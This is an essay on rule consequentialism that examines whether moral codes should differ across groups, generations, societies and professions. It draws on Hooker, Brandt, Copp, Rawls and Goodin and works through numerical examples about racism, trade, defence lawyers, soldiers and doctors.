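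Portmore adds that Hooker may already be committed to some variation between groups, because expected value depends on what people know, and Earth knows about Zargon but Zargon doesn't know about Earth. From Zargon's position, which leaves out Earth's contribution, Code E is worth 172,000 and the other code 19,500. Code E has the higher value from either position, but in other cases the two populations would select different codes. Hooker could try to avoid this by using all the evidence available at the time, even if some people are unaware of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests. But it is hard to see how evidence on Earth is available to Zargonians, who can never receive it. In any case, Portmore points out that this kind of variation wouldn't answer the main objection, since Earth would still have to follow Code E.

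Separate codes avoid Portmore's objection but not a more general one. In *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, Podgorski argues that what you ought to do shouldn't depend on what would happen in possible worlds you can't bring about. In one example, a device will produce endless good if everyone in the world does a jumping jack at noon every day, but a second device will destroy the universe if anyone does one at noon while the rule requiring it lacks universal support. The simplest form of rule consequentialism selects the jumping-jack rule because universal compliance would have such good results, even though anyone who obeys the rule before everyone supports it will destroy the universe.

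Podgorski thinks that versions with partial acceptance have the same flaw, because they too judge rules by worlds that no individual can bring about. The relative view seems to have this problem as well. We could set the first device to go off only when every group has internalized a particular code, and the second to go off when only some of them have. Jenkins's formulation would then favour an arrangement that is disastrous for any one group to follow alone. Podgorski's case is therefore a reason to doubt both the single-code and the several-code views, although Portmore's is a reason to prefer several codes to one.

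### Morality as a shared code

Hooker rejects separate codes mainly because he thinks morality should be shared, a reason that has little to do with the codes' results. In a passage that Jenkins quotes, he writes that relativizing codes to groups leads towards relativizing them to individuals, and so abandons the idea that "morality should be thought of as a collective, shared code". He says that rule consequentialism gives all of us the same guidelines and goals in our moral thinking, and he connects this with the view that moral rules should be suitable for everyone to know about.

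He also cites the philosopher Bernard Gert, who held that we should teach morality to everyone, endorse it as a society and urge everyone to follow it. In Gert's words, "The requirements of morality apply to all rational persons."

Jenkins points out that Gert's sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that a single set of requirements applies to everybody, or that everybody is subject to some moral requirements or other, just as "everyone must obey the law" can be true in every country even though the laws differ. The weaker reading is compatible with separate codes. The remark about teaching morality to everyone fits that reading less well, since it suggests one body of rules for all to learn. But the remark is a statement of the universal view, not an argument for it, and Jenkins notes that virtue ethicists and many act consequentialists don't think of morality that way.

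The demand for public rules doesn't settle whether a society should have one code or several, either. A society could publish all its codes, teach everyone which groups have which rules, and explain why. People would know what to expect from one another, as the patients did when they heard about the doctors' duty of confidentiality. But they would still lack a single set of rules that all of them had internalized.

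How much that matters depends on what morality is for. Hooker accepts the philosopher David Copp's view that morality's purpose is to dispose the members of a society to live together with little conflict, meet their needs and cooperate on projects they care about. This explains why a shared code is valuable among people who meet, trade and make promises, but not why Earth should share one with Zargon. Hooker's argument is therefore strongest where groups interact, which is where Jenkins's example of isolated planets is least informative, and it is too weak to support one code for everyone everywhere.

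Even among people who interact, cooperation doesn't always require the same rules for all. A ship's crew share an enterprise, though the cook and the navigator have different duties. A universalist would say that the crew share a conditional code that assigns those duties. The idea of a shared enterprise is compatible with that view, but also with separate codes that everyone knows and endorses.

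Jenkins accepts that most people are very strongly committed to a universal morality, and proposes to weigh that commitment directly against the benefits of World 4. Simplicity would favour one code over two if the results were the same, but Jenkins replies that the results are better in World 4. Jenkins then compares the conviction that morality is universal with the conviction that we should secure benefits that have no downside, and judges that the result is "at least a wash" and may favour separate codes. Jenkins (2016) repeats in *Rule Consequentialism and Moral Relativism* that the two convictions must be weighed against each other.

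That verdict seems too generous in the case of rich and poor. The benefit of World 4 does not justify giving up a firm conviction, because it is small, depends on rising learning burdens, and disappears once enough people change class. In Portmore's case, separate codes look much better, because the benefit is certain by stipulation and the commitment to a shared code plays no role. Someone who accepts rule consequentialism purely to promote well-being has no such conviction to weigh and should adopt whichever arrangement has the best expected results, even if that is a single code.

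### Generations and groups

Jenkins also accuses Hooker of inconsistency. Because Hooker's formula tests codes on each new generation, the ideal code can change over time, so an act could be right in one century and wrong in another. Jenkins calls this diachronic relativism and contrasts it with synchronic relativism, which allows variation between people alive at the same time. Hooker rejects synchronic relativism, but Jenkins argues that Hooker's reasons for accepting diachronic relativism support it too.

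One of Hooker's reasons is that generations face different problems. A code may need new rules about global warming, for instance, and can drop rules for dealing with evils that a society has largely overcome. Jenkins replies that groups alive today also face different problems, including different problems from global warming. Hooker also allows that a change in human nature could call for a new code, and Jenkins similarly replies that people already differ from one another.

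Another of Hooker's reasons for imagining a new generation is to keep existing prejudices from counting against a better code. Jenkins thinks Hooker could get this result without letting codes vary over time, by declaring that the burden of overcoming racism, sexism and homophobia doesn't count. This would work, but it would require a list of the attitudes to exclude. Imagining children who have not yet learned any morality excludes all inherited prejudices, including ones we haven't recognized.

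Jenkins rejects a reply that Hooker could make, that generations, unlike groups, have no contact with each other. Jenkins argues that what we do now affects people in the distant future, and that generations overlap, with no single moment when one leaves and the next arrives.

Still, it is too strong to call Hooker inconsistent. He could hold that everyone alive at a given time has the same ideal code, which changes with circumstances, just as a country can amend its laws without having different laws for different citizens. People would then share a code with everyone they deal with, as the argument for a shared morality requires, whereas codes for different groups would give neighbours different codes.

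It is hard to say which code applies to older people. Suppose a woman of eighty internalized the ideal code of her childhood, and new problems have since made a different code ideal. If the new code applies to her, she can do wrong by faithfully following the rules that were best when she learned them. She may have a good excuse and so not be blameworthy, but Hooker wanted to keep wrongness close to blameworthiness. If the old code still applies to her, she and the grandchildren she lives with are subject to different codes, and Hooker has allowed the kind of variation he rejects between groups.

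Conditional rules could reduce the problem. A rule such as "limit any activity that seriously damages the environment other people depend on" can remain in the code while the activities it covers change. Jenkins suggests that Hooker would do best to give up variation over time, which would take only a slight change to his formula. But nobody can write conditions for unforeseen problems, so a code that never changed would sometimes have worse expected results than one that did.

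## Different codes for different societies

If a code can change when conditions change, it could presumably also differ between places with different conditions. A desert society has more use for strict rules about sharing water than a rainforest society does. Several philosophers have looked for the best code for a particular society rather than for everyone. They disagree about which facts about a society may affect the choice of code, and the hardest case is its members' existing moral beliefs.

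### Brandt and the agent's society

Richard Brandt defended theories of this kind for more than thirty years and changed his wording in ways that matter here. In *Toward a Credible Form of Utilitarianism* (1963), he imagined everyone in the agent's society coming to regard a learnable set of rules as binding, except that people would keep any moral convictions they had already settled on. The right rules were those that would do the most good in that situation, so people's existing convictions directly affected which rules were right.

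*Some Merits of One Form of Rule-Utilitarianism* (1967) has a simpler test, under which a code is ideal for a society if its "currency" there would produce at least as much good per person as the currency of any other code. Currency means, roughly, that a large majority of adults subscribe to the code and that people know this. Climate, wealth and institutions affect how much good a code does, so different societies can have different ideal codes.

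In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt turned to what rational people would choose. He held that an act is wrong if it would violate any code that all fully rational people would tend to support for the agent's society if they expected to spend a lifetime there. This leaves open whether they should count the upheaval of replacing the present code. People who expected to live through it would have an obvious reason to do so. But Brandt warned, in a passage Timothy Miller quotes, against pressing for an exact account of what a rational person aims at in supporting a code's currency.

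In *Facts, Values, and Morality* (1996), Brandt was still discussing the burden of teaching a code. That burden varies with what the learners already believe.

### Copp and the needs of a society

David Copp's *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995) also ties right and wrong to societies, but leaves out existing moral beliefs. Copp's *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* restates the theory and amends it. In the original version, a code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it over any other as its shared code, whether or not anyone actually makes the choice. The choice would be rational if it served the society's needs and values. The amended version drops rational choice, which would itself have needed a justification, and holds that the justified code is the one that would best enable the society to meet its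 needs and further its non-moral values.

According to Copp, an act can be wrong relative to one society's justified code but not relative to another's, much as an object weighs less on Mars than on Earth. He thinks all societies have the same needs, so their justified codes differ mainly because their circumstances do. A justified code must be one that people could come to accept, given basic human psychology, but Copp sets aside the moral attitudes they already have, because these may be misguided. In one of his examples, the members of a society firmly reject birth control, although the code that would best serve the society's needs permits it.

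Copp treats whether any rules suit every society as an empirical question, and he finds it plausible that some do. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* (1997), he argues that his theory allows some acts to be wrong without qualification. In *Morality and Society*, a reply to Anton Leist's charge that the theory has "nasty" implications, he adds that moral truths could in principle have been different but are most likely "morally necessary". If every society needs a rule against torture, for instance, torture is wrong relative to all of them, just as a boulder outweighs a pebble on any planet.

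Copp judges a society's code by that society's needs rather than by everyone's good, so his view isn't rule consequentialism in the usual sense. The difference matters a great deal when members of different societies deal with each other, but hardly at all for rules about sharing water within one society.

### Michigan and Mississippi

Getting people to internalize a code means moving from one state of affairs to another, so a rule consequentialist has to specify the starting point. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hooker gives two reasons for rejecting the natural choice, which is the code that the society already accepts.

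Hooker's main reason is the one that led him to imagine children with no moral beliefs. Otherwise, an entrenched prejudice, such as the belief that women should be subservient to men, would count against a better code. His other reason is that the answer leads to an unattractive relativism. Moving to a non-racist code is much harder from a racist code than from another non-racist one, so two societies could have different ideal codes merely because one has a worse past. Hooker wants the theory to endorse the same code for 1960s Michigan as for 1960s Mississippi, and he gets that result by starting from children who have not yet been taught any morality.

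Suppose a non-racist code does 100 units of good per generation and a racist code does 60, counting everyone, including the people the racist code harms. Teaching either code to children who have not yet learned a code takes 10 units. Converting adults who already hold the racist code takes another 50 units, but only once.

| In a society that now holds the racist code | Non-racist code | Racist code |
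|---|---|---|
| One generation, from untaught children | 100 − 10 = 90 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| One generation, from present beliefs | 100 − 10 − 50 = 40 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Two generations, from present beliefs | 200 − 20 − 50 = 130 | 120 − 20 = 100 |

Counting present beliefs makes the racist code ideal if we look only one generation ahead. Over two generations the non-racist code is ideal, because the work of conversion happens once and the benefits recur. So counting existing beliefs need not favor segregation if we look far enough ahead. But Hooker's main objection still applies. If conversion took 90 units, the racist code would be ideal over two generations as well, and the strength of people's prejudices shouldn't be able to make a racist code ideal over any period.

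Existing beliefs have more influence when the codes are close in value. If a new code were only 2 units better per generation, it would take twenty-five generations to make up for a conversion burden of 50. Counting the burden seems sensible here, at least if the old code is harmless, because few people would want to re-educate a whole society for so small an improvement.

Jenkins reports Hooker's further argument that satisfying "external" preferences, such as preferences about other people, isn't a plausible part of anyone's well-being. If so, a racist loses no well-being merely because other people now get equal treatment. But conversion still involves guilt, family quarrels and years of persuasion, which make people's lives worse whatever we think of their preferences. To exclude these burdens too, Hooker needs to assume that the new code is taught to children who haven't yet learned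 any other.

The Michigan and Mississippi example is persuasive, but it supports less than Hooker wants. It is objectionable for the two states to get different codes because of racism, but hardly anyone would mind if Michigan's code had a stronger rule about taking in stranded travellers because its winters can kill them. Imagining untaught children removes inherited beliefs from the comparison but leaves differences in climate. To rule out local codes altogether, Hooker needs the separate assumption that each code must be tested on "everyone everywhere". A theory could instead ask which code would be best to teach to the untaught children of one society. Brandt's theory could take this form, and Copp's already comes close to it.

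Institutions are harder to classify than winters. Mississippi had segregated schools in the early 1960s, and a code suited to those schools might require people to tolerate them. The beliefs that produced the schools would then influence the ideal code indirectly. A defender of local codes could reply that a good code should include rules for reforming bad institutions. That is reasonable, but it means we can't treat institutions as fixed, as we do the weather. Copp's allowance for a society's non-moral values needs similar care, since a society might describe its concern with racial purity as a matter of taste or tradition.

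Hooker also gives existing morality some role, since he breaks ties between codes by their closeness to conventional morality. Conventional morality differs from place to place, so either the tie-breaker selects different codes in different societies or Hooker has to say whose conventions count. Timothy Miller notes that Hooker has accepted an incremental approach to improving codes, because we may be unable to identify the ideal one. Miller says this adds variation over time. Societies that improve their codes step by step from different starting points could also have different codes at the same time, perhaps for a long while.

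### What the teaching version adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Kahn, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller for arguments that rule consequentialism should allow social variation. According to Timothy Miller, Dale Miller prefers theories that identify the best code for a particular social group, and Dale Miller's version varies with both time and culture. In his own article, Timothy Miller mainly defends judging codes by the results of teaching them. He also urges rule consequentialists to think harder about where in the theory they place their stipulated assumptions.

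One of those assumptions is that the children are untaught, and a theorist can accept the teaching version without giving it up. Tim Mulgan, who also defends a teaching version, keeps Hooker's way of counting the burden. The teaching version by itself doesn't require local codes either, since Dale Miller's definition of general adoption is compatible with teaching one code to the whole world.

Still, teaching makes the local view more natural. Dale Miller writes that moral teaching happens in families, schools, churches and the media, and most of these belong to a particular society. A society can plan what its own children learn, but no institution plans the moral education of humanity. Local teachers can also leave out rules that their pupils will rarely need. These practical advantages would be smaller if most people moved often or got their moral education from the same international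 media.

The teachers' own beliefs, already a problem for Hooker, create a further problem here because they differ from place to place. If the adults of 1960s Mississippi taught a non-racist code, many of them would probably teach it badly. The code would then score lower there than in Michigan, even though the children in both states started with no moral beliefs. A defender of the teaching version can stipulate equally willing teachers everywhere, but this makes the forecast less realistic, and realism was part of that version's appeal. For beliefs like racism, the stipulation seems worth the loss of realism.

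Local codes may also differ even when they contain the same rules. Timothy Miller quotes Henry Sidgwick's observation that the moralities of two societies often differ more in emphasis than in the rules they include. A desert society and a rainforest society could both teach children not to waste water, but the desert society could teach them to feel much guiltier about wasting it.

### A migrant and a commuter

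Suppose an island has no public insurance, and its ideal code requires people to support relatives who lose their jobs. The mainland has public insurance, and its code requires people to pay their contributions honestly but requires much less support for relatives. A woman moves from the island to the mainland, leaving behind a brother who has just lost his job.

Brandt's formula refers to the agent's society but doesn't specify when someone who moves becomes a member of the new one. If she keeps the island's code, she may have no duty to contribute to the insurance that now protects her. If she takes on the mainland's code when she arrives, her brother loses support that the island's code gave him good reason to expect. The best results probably come from keeping some of the old duties and adding some of the new ones. She should contribute to the insurance because she can now draw on it,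 and help her brother because he still can't. This could be more demanding than either code alone, so a good arrangement would limit how much she owes in total.

Her case also shows a drawback of starting with untaught children. They have no earlier code to unlearn, so the test leaves out the effort she has to make, just as it leaves out the effort of giving up racism. But her old habits were good ones on the island, and there is nothing wrong with counting the difficulty of changing them. Jenkins suggests that Hooker simply exclude the burden of overcoming particular prejudices, which would let us treat her differently from the racist.

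A man who lives on the island and works on the mainland belongs to both societies. Where one code requires something and the other merely permits it, he can satisfy both by following the stricter one. But suppose the island's code requires him to give his spare money to an unemployed cousin, and the mainland's code requires him to pay it into the insurance fund. Copp can say that not paying into the fund is wrong relative to the mainland but not relative to the island. Both statements may be true, but the man can spend the money only once, so he still needs to know which code has priority.

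It may be unclear how many societies a person belongs to. In *The Concept of a Society*, Copp (2010) acknowledges that philosophers lack an adequate account of what a society is and that some find the concept unacceptably vague. Michigan and Mississippi, for example, are states in one country, so defenders of a theory that gives each society its own code have to decide whether the two are separate societies before comparing the states' codes.

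### Selling an engine across a border

Trade is a harder test, because each party relies on what the other will do. Suppose one used engine in four has a hidden fault that the seller knows about. An undetected fault does 400 units of damage, so a buyer who isn't told about faults and doesn't check for them loses 100 units on average. Telling the buyer takes the seller 5 units of effort. Getting the engine inspected takes an islander 30 units, but a mainlander only 4, because the mainland has public inspectors.

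The best rule on the island is that sellers must disclose faults, since 5 is less than 30. The best rule on the mainland is that sellers must not lie but buyers should arrange their own inspections, since 4 is less than 5. Each rule works well in its own society. The table shows the expected losses from one sale in each direction between the island and the mainland.

| Rule for sales across the border | Mainlander sells to islander | Islander sells to mainlander | Total |
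|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own code, unaware of the other's | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| Both know that the seller's code applies | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Both know that the buyer's code applies | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Both follow a shared rule requiring disclosure | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Under Brandt's formula, the code of the agent's own society determines whether an act is wrong, so the mainland seller who says nothing to the trusting islander does no wrong unless the mainland's code has a special rule for foreign buyers. A rule consequentialist has good reason to include one, because the islander's loss counts as much as a mainlander's. Copp's theory protects the islander less securely, because the mainland's needs determine its code, and honest dealing with foreigners may serve those needs only if the mainland depends on their continued business. Copp argues that his theory allows members of other societies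 to have moral status in their own right, but whether the mainland's justified code gives them that status depends on the mainland's needs.

Applying the buyer's code does slightly better than the shared rule in this example. But sellers would have to learn the rules of every country they sold to, and that would soon use up the single unit saved. The shared rule is probably better for people who trade widely.

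The two societies need a shared rule about whose code applies, because they may choose conflicting rules if each decides for itself. Suppose the mainlanders decide on the seller's code and the islanders on the buyer's. A mainland seller will say nothing to an islander who expects to hear about faults. An islander selling to a mainlander will also say nothing, because mainland buyers usually arrange their own inspections. But this buyer doesn't arrange one, because he expects the islander to follow the island's code. The expected loss is now 100 in each direction, or 200 in total, which is worse than when neither side knew anything about the other's code.

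So the two societies need at least one shared rule about which code applies when their members deal with each other. Each could teach this rule as part of its own code, so they don't need a separate international one. The rule doesn't have to cover societies they never deal with. But the two societies have to choose it together, and the more they deal with each other, the more such rules they will need to share.

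## Different codes for professions and other roles

A desert society's rules about water mostly govern how its members treat each other. Doctors, lawyers and soldiers are groups too, but their rules mostly govern how they treat people outside the group, such as patients, courts and enemies. Any case for giving a profession its own code must therefore start from what the profession does for everyone else.

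### Practices and the acts within them

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. A practice is an activity, such as a trial or a game, defined by rules that set up offices, moves and penalties. In Rawls's example, a boy asks why J went to jail, and his father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the answer is that it protects everyone else. A judge has to justify a punishment by pointing to the crime, while a legislator designing a system of punishment can consider its future effects on society.

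Rawls uses the distinction to answer E. F. Carritt, who argued that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if that would stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this. He imagines an institution called "telishment", whose officials may frame an innocent man during a crime wave if they think it would benefit society. It would be hard to keep a check on the officials, and people would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. Rawls concludes that telishment would almost certainly do more harm than good. If so, the best rules don't give judges this power, and a judge can't claim it by pointing to the good one hanging would do.

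Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether usefulness would definitely rule out telishment. Rawls's reasons are plausible but are not a proof. They are strongest if people know the institution exists, and Rawls does think the rules of a practice must be public.

Rawls also argues that some acts are possible only within a practice. Nobody can steal a base unless a game of baseball is going on, and a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has misunderstood the game. Similarly, a judge can sentence a criminal only within a legal system. But most duties of a role concern acts that are possible without the practice. A doctor who reveals a patient's secret at dinner has revealed it, whatever the rules of medicine are. Rawls himself thinks that practices define relatively few of the acts in moral life. To explain the doctor's duty,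 a rule consequentialist has to show that a rule of secrecy does more good than leaving the matter to each doctor's discretion.

### Sharing out general duties

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, derives such special duties from general ones, calling them "distributed general duties". Everyone has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds of people on a beach swim out at once, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. Appointing a lifeguard solves the problem by giving one person special responsibility for rescues. The beach may have hired her because she swims well, but her responsibility comes from the appointment, so a stronger swimmer sunbathing nearby doesn't have it.

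Goodin makes the same point about hospitals, where patients do better with a particular doctor than with an equal share of every doctor's time. Suppose ten doctors look after a hundred patients, and a doctor needs twenty minutes to learn a patient's history. Learning the histories takes about 33 hours in total if each patient has one doctor, and about 333 hours if every doctor treats every patient.

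Goodin argues that special duties get all their moral force from general ones. Some philosophers think this account is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes a common argument that consequentialism can't accommodate genuine special obligations, which give one person reasons that other people don't have. A rule consequentialist can include such duties in a code but can't treat them as basic. This seems a weakness in the case of parents, whose duty to their children doesn't feel like an administrative convenience. It matters less for professions, since few people would object if a hospital moved patients from one doctor's list to another's.

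Rawls and Goodin together suggest a two-step test for a role, which asks whether the role is worth having and which rules would make it work best. The steps depend on each other, because a police force might be valuable under good rules but worse than having none under bad ones. So the test should compare a society without the role to one that has it under its best rules, counting the effects on everyone.

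### Physicians

Rhodes (2019), in *Why not common morality?*, argues that medical ethics is not everyday morality applied to medicine, and gives seven examples. Five are things that ordinary people may do but clinicians may not. A nurse in a crowded emergency room may not sit in a corner with a newspaper and a coffee, and doctors may not use horoscopes to make decisions about their patients, gossip about them, avoid those of bad character or have sex with them, even if they are consenting adults. The other two, asking about a stranger's bowel habits and assessing whether an adult is fit to make a decision, are things doctors must do that would be rude or presumptuous in anyone else.

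Rhodes traces these differences to powers that society gives only to doctors. Doctors may cut people open, give them poisonous drugs and sometimes treat them against their will. Because these powers are dangerous, Rhodes's list of sixteen duties begins with seeking trust and deserving it. The more specific duties, such as confidentiality, are necessary for gaining or keeping that trust.

Among others, Rhodes criticizes Bernard Gert, whom Hooker cites in support of a single morality for everyone. Gert and his colleagues base doctors' duties on general rules such as "Keep your promise" and "Do your duty". Rhodes objects that the same premises can't lead to opposite conclusions for doctors and everyone else. But the premises aren't quite the same, because the argument about doctors includes the premise that the person is a doctor. Similarly, someone who has promised to wake a friend at five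 in the morning must do so, though it would be unkind without the promise.

The seven examples therefore show that doctors have different duties, but a shared code with conditional rules could also produce those duties. Rhodes's explanation fits rule consequentialism rather well. Rhodes imagines an early society that lets some members develop medical skills, and works out what rules would make it safe to trust them. Even if medical ethics does not derive from everyday morality, both could derive from the rule-consequentialist test.

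Rhodes also holds that the profession should define its own duties, because only its members adequately understand the risks and benefits of what they do. In a published reply, *Roles, professions and ethics*, Holm (2019) has considerable sympathy with the claim that medical ethics is distinct but is very sceptical about letting doctors decide its content. Holm notes that physicians and surgeons were once strictly separate professions, and asks whether American, British, Indian and Papuan medicine are one profession today. Health care and legal systems vary, so the same service may carry different risks in different countries and call for different professional rules.

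A rule consequentialist should share Holm's scepticism. Doctors know more than patients about what a treatment does, but less about what would keep patients away from a clinic. Doctors also have an interest in lenient rules about reporting each other's mistakes. Their expertise is a good reason to consult them at length, but not to let them decide alone.

A shared conditional rule would work as well as a separate code for some duties but not others. If everyone internalizes the rule that doctors must not have sex with patients, a patient is more likely to recognize an advance as an abuse and report it. But patients gain almost nothing by internalizing Rhodes's rule that doctors should respond to requests from their peers. The best arrangement is probably a few shared rules about what patients rely on, and a longer code that only doctors learn.

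### Defence lawyers

Suppose a lawyer learns that her client committed a robbery and defends him vigorously anyway. Outside a courtroom, it would usually be wrong to help a robber escape punishment. Goodin argues that accused people are better served by keeping the same advocate than by having a different one at each hearing, and that adversarial trials require an advocate for each side. This is a good reason to have defence lawyers, but it doesn't yet show that they should try hard for clients they believe to be guilty.

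An alternative rule would have lawyers give a full defence only to clients they believe. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants are guilty, and lawyers judge guilt and innocence correctly nine times in ten. With a full defence, 15% of guilty defendants go free and 5% of innocent ones go to prison. With a half-hearted defence, 5% of guilty defendants go free and 30% of innocent ones go to prison.

| Rule for lawyers | Guilty people who go free | Innocent people who go to prison |
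|---|---|---|
| Defend every client fully | 12 | 1 |
| Defend fully only clients you believe | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| The same, if clients hide facts from their lawyers | 4.8 | 2.4 |

In the first two rows, defending everyone fully lets 7.2 more guilty people go free than the selective rule does, and keeps only 0.5 more innocent people out of prison. Full defense is therefore better only if imprisoning an innocent person is more than about 14 times as bad as freeing a guilty one. The jurist William Blackstone put the ratio at ten to one, which would make the selective rule better.

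But clients, including innocent ones, will hide awkward facts if they know their lawyer is judging them. An innocent man who happened to be near the scene may not mention it, leaving his lawyer unprepared when the prosecutor does. The third row shows the result if this doubles the rate at which innocent people go to prison despite a full defence, from 5% to 10%. Zeal for everyone then keeps 1.4 innocent people out of prison, and the threshold falls to about five to one. So in this example the case for zeal depends more on clients' trust than on the risk that lawyers will misjudge them.

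A narrower rule would let lawyers defend a client less zealously only when the client has privately confessed. Lawyers would be unlikely to misjudge anyone, but guilty clients would soon learn not to confess, so the rule would rarely apply. It is therefore easier than it first appears to justify zealously defending a client who admits his guilt.

This argument supports testing the evidence and making the prosecution prove its case, but not forging documents or coaching witnesses to lie, since trials would be much less useful if lawyers did that. Goodin adds that lawyers may press their clients' cases as hard as they can only if everyone has legal representation. Read strictly, this condition would forbid a full defence for one prisoner because another has no lawyer, which seems too strong. It is more plausible if it requires only that both sides of a case have lawyers. A landlord's lawyer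 should hold back against a tenant who has no lawyer, but a defence lawyer facing a state prosecutor need not.

A shared conditional rule would work about as well for defense lawyers as a separate code. "If you are defending someone in court, do everything for them that the law allows" is short and easy to teach. It also helps for people outside the profession to accept the rule, because otherwise they may shun lawyers who defend unpopular clients, and innocent people accused of terrible crimes will then struggle to find a lawyer.

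### Soldiers

Brandt (1972), in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war*, asked which rules of war rational and impartial people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. He thought they would choose the rules with the greatest utility, provided that these left a country enough force to overpower its enemy. Rules against abusing prisoners or harming civilians in occupied territory easily pass this test, because such acts contribute little or nothing to victory. The blog post *Brandt, Utilitarianism, and the Rules of War* (2008) objects that impartial people could accept many conflicting sets of rules. This objection is weaker against rule consequentialists who don't use an imaginary choice to justify their standard.

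In a talk published in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee 1980), Brandt explained why officers need fixed rules. Commanders can't be expected to weigh long-run utilities in the heat of combat, so an officer "must go by a book". His example was a rule from an American army manual against using an atomic weapon that would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He didn't endorse that figure, but he insisted that enemy civilians count equally. He argued that enemy soldiers also have a right to life, since they presumably had no part in the decisions that led to the war.

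Brandt's officer is in much the same position as Rawls's judge, because the people who wrote the rules have already weighed the consequences. *The pseudo kindness of wartime lawbreakers* takes a similar view of international humanitarian law. The law aims to reduce the total harm of war, but its unqualified rules don't allow a commander to break them on the ground that brutality would be kinder overall.

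Jenkins proposes a code for soldiers and policymakers that would minimize the horror of war, meaning suffering and death that are especially gruesome or tragic. The code's rules are nearly absolute. For instance, a soldier may not use a human shield, even if that is the only way to survive. Workers in a bomb factory don't need to internalize this code, because they have no control over whether the bombs fall on soldiers or civilians.

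Jenkins also considers enemies who break the rules. Hooker's theory releases people from some duties towards rule-breakers when complying would require a significant personal sacrifice. In war, complying would almost always require one, so a single violation could free the other side to do nearly anything. Jenkins would instead require soldiers to bear substantial burdens before breaking the rules, and allow them to break the rules only when something terrible, beyond the normal horrors of war, is almost certain to happen otherwise.

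Minimizing horror can't be the whole standard, though. If every soldier and policymaker internalized a rule against fighting, there would be no war and none of its horror, so Jenkins's test seems to favour pacifism even for a country defending itself against a murderous invader. Brandt avoids this result by requiring that the rules leave enough force to win. A rule consequentialist could also avoid it by counting all effects on everyone's well-being, of which the horror of war is only one, although a large one.

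Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, argues that the validity of some restrictions on war doesn't depend simply on their usefulness. Even if massacring a village really would shorten a war and save more lives than it took, Brandt's officer can refuse because the rules forbid massacres, and they forbid them because officers with discretion would commit too many. The verdict is right, but the explanation barely addresses the wrong done to these particular villagers. Rule consequentialists have to accept this as a limitation of their view.

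Civilians don't need to internalize most of the soldiers' code unless many of them are likely to be drafted. But soldiers on opposing sides need the same rules, because a white flag is useless if the enemy doesn't recognize it. A separate code for soldiers therefore works best when countries share it, even if their other rules differ.

### Excuses and bad roles

A reader wrote to AskPhilosophers that a lawyer's appeal to "role morality" to defend some dubious behaviour seemed "somewhat bogus". Such suspicion is often justified. Under the two-step test, a role permits an act only if the role is worth having and the best rules for it allow the act. If the best rules for doctors require them to disclose their mistakes, a hospital policy of concealment doesn't make concealment right. Rawls likewise denies that his view is conservative, saying that quoting a practice's rules is no answer to someone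 who challenges the practice itself.

Roles would lose much of their value if everyone who held one replaced its rules with their own guess about the ideal ones. A good code would probably require people to follow the established rules of a worthwhile role, unless those rules are clearly harmful, and to argue for better ones while following them. Someone who obeys a mistaken rule in good faith may act wrongly without deserving much blame.

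A bad role can have efficient rules. Rawls limits telishment to periods when crimes like the one charged are common, and this may well be a sensible rule for the officials who carry it out. But the role isn't worth having, so it doesn't permit them to frame innocent people, and the ordinary rule against doing so applies to them.

Some bad roles will exist anyway, and a code may need rules for the people in them. Soldiers shouldn't fight in an unjust war, but if they do, they should take prisoners rather than kill those who surrender. This rule limits the harm they do without making the war permissible. Such rules may also make a bad role look respectable and help it survive. For torturers, that danger is probably decisive, and a flat prohibition is better than a code of good practice. For soldiers, it seems much smaller than the benefit to prisoners.

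### One person with two roles

An army doctor has duties both as a doctor and as an officer. The duty to provide care based on need, which is on Rhodes's list, could mean treating a badly wounded enemy first. An officer's duty to help win the battle could mean first treating soldiers with minor wounds, who can return to the fight. Neither duty determines which should take priority.

We can settle this by comparing the results of different priority rules. If army doctors on both sides treat the worst injuries first, wounded soldiers can expect care after capture and have less reason to fight to the death. If doctors put military needs first, each army gets a few soldiers back sooner, but its wounded lose that assurance. The medical duty should therefore probably take priority while the doctor is treating patients.

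A code can't include a separate priority rule for every possible conflict between roles, since even ten roles form 45 pairs. Preventing a conflict is often simpler. A judge can step aside when her brother is on trial, and a lawyer can refuse to represent both sides in a divorce. When a conflict is unavoidable, a reasonable general rule is to give priority to the role that people are relying on at that moment.

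This rule can be very demanding. Suppose a lifeguard sees his daughter drowning at one end of the beach and two strangers drowning at the other, and can't reach both places in time. The strangers went into the water relying on him, but few parents could internalize a rule that required them to leave their own child. That is a good reason not to include such a requirement. The beach could instead have a second lifeguard on duty when the first one's family is swimming.

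Rules of this kind need to be shared more widely than either role's own code. The medical profession can't settle the army doctor's priorities alone, because the army will have its own view, and wounded soldiers on both sides need to know what to expect.

### People the role leaves out

Goodin considers a hospital patient who has not been assigned a doctor because of a clerical error. The hospital's doctors still can't ignore him. Their special duties were only a way of carrying out the general duty to help, so that duty remains when the assignment fails. Goodin also worries that onlookers may do nothing while a lifeguard botches a rescue, because they think it is her job. He concludes that a system of roles needs backup responsibilities. The hospital might require the senior doctor on each shift to take any patient who has no doctor, since a duty that belongs equally to everyone can easily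 go undone.

A role can also endanger outsiders. Suppose that 100 bus drivers have a condition that causes blackouts. Under strict confidentiality, all of them see a doctor and get treated, but 20 ignore the advice to stop driving. If doctors may warn the bus company, those 20 lose their routes, but some drivers will avoid doctors and keep driving untreated. If an untreated driver is twice as dangerous as a treated one, the exception protects passengers only if fewer than ten drivers stay away. Rhodes accepts that some exceptions to confidentiality are justified, and whether this is one of them depends on the passengers' safety as well as the drivers' trust in their doctors.

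## Different codes for agents of different ability

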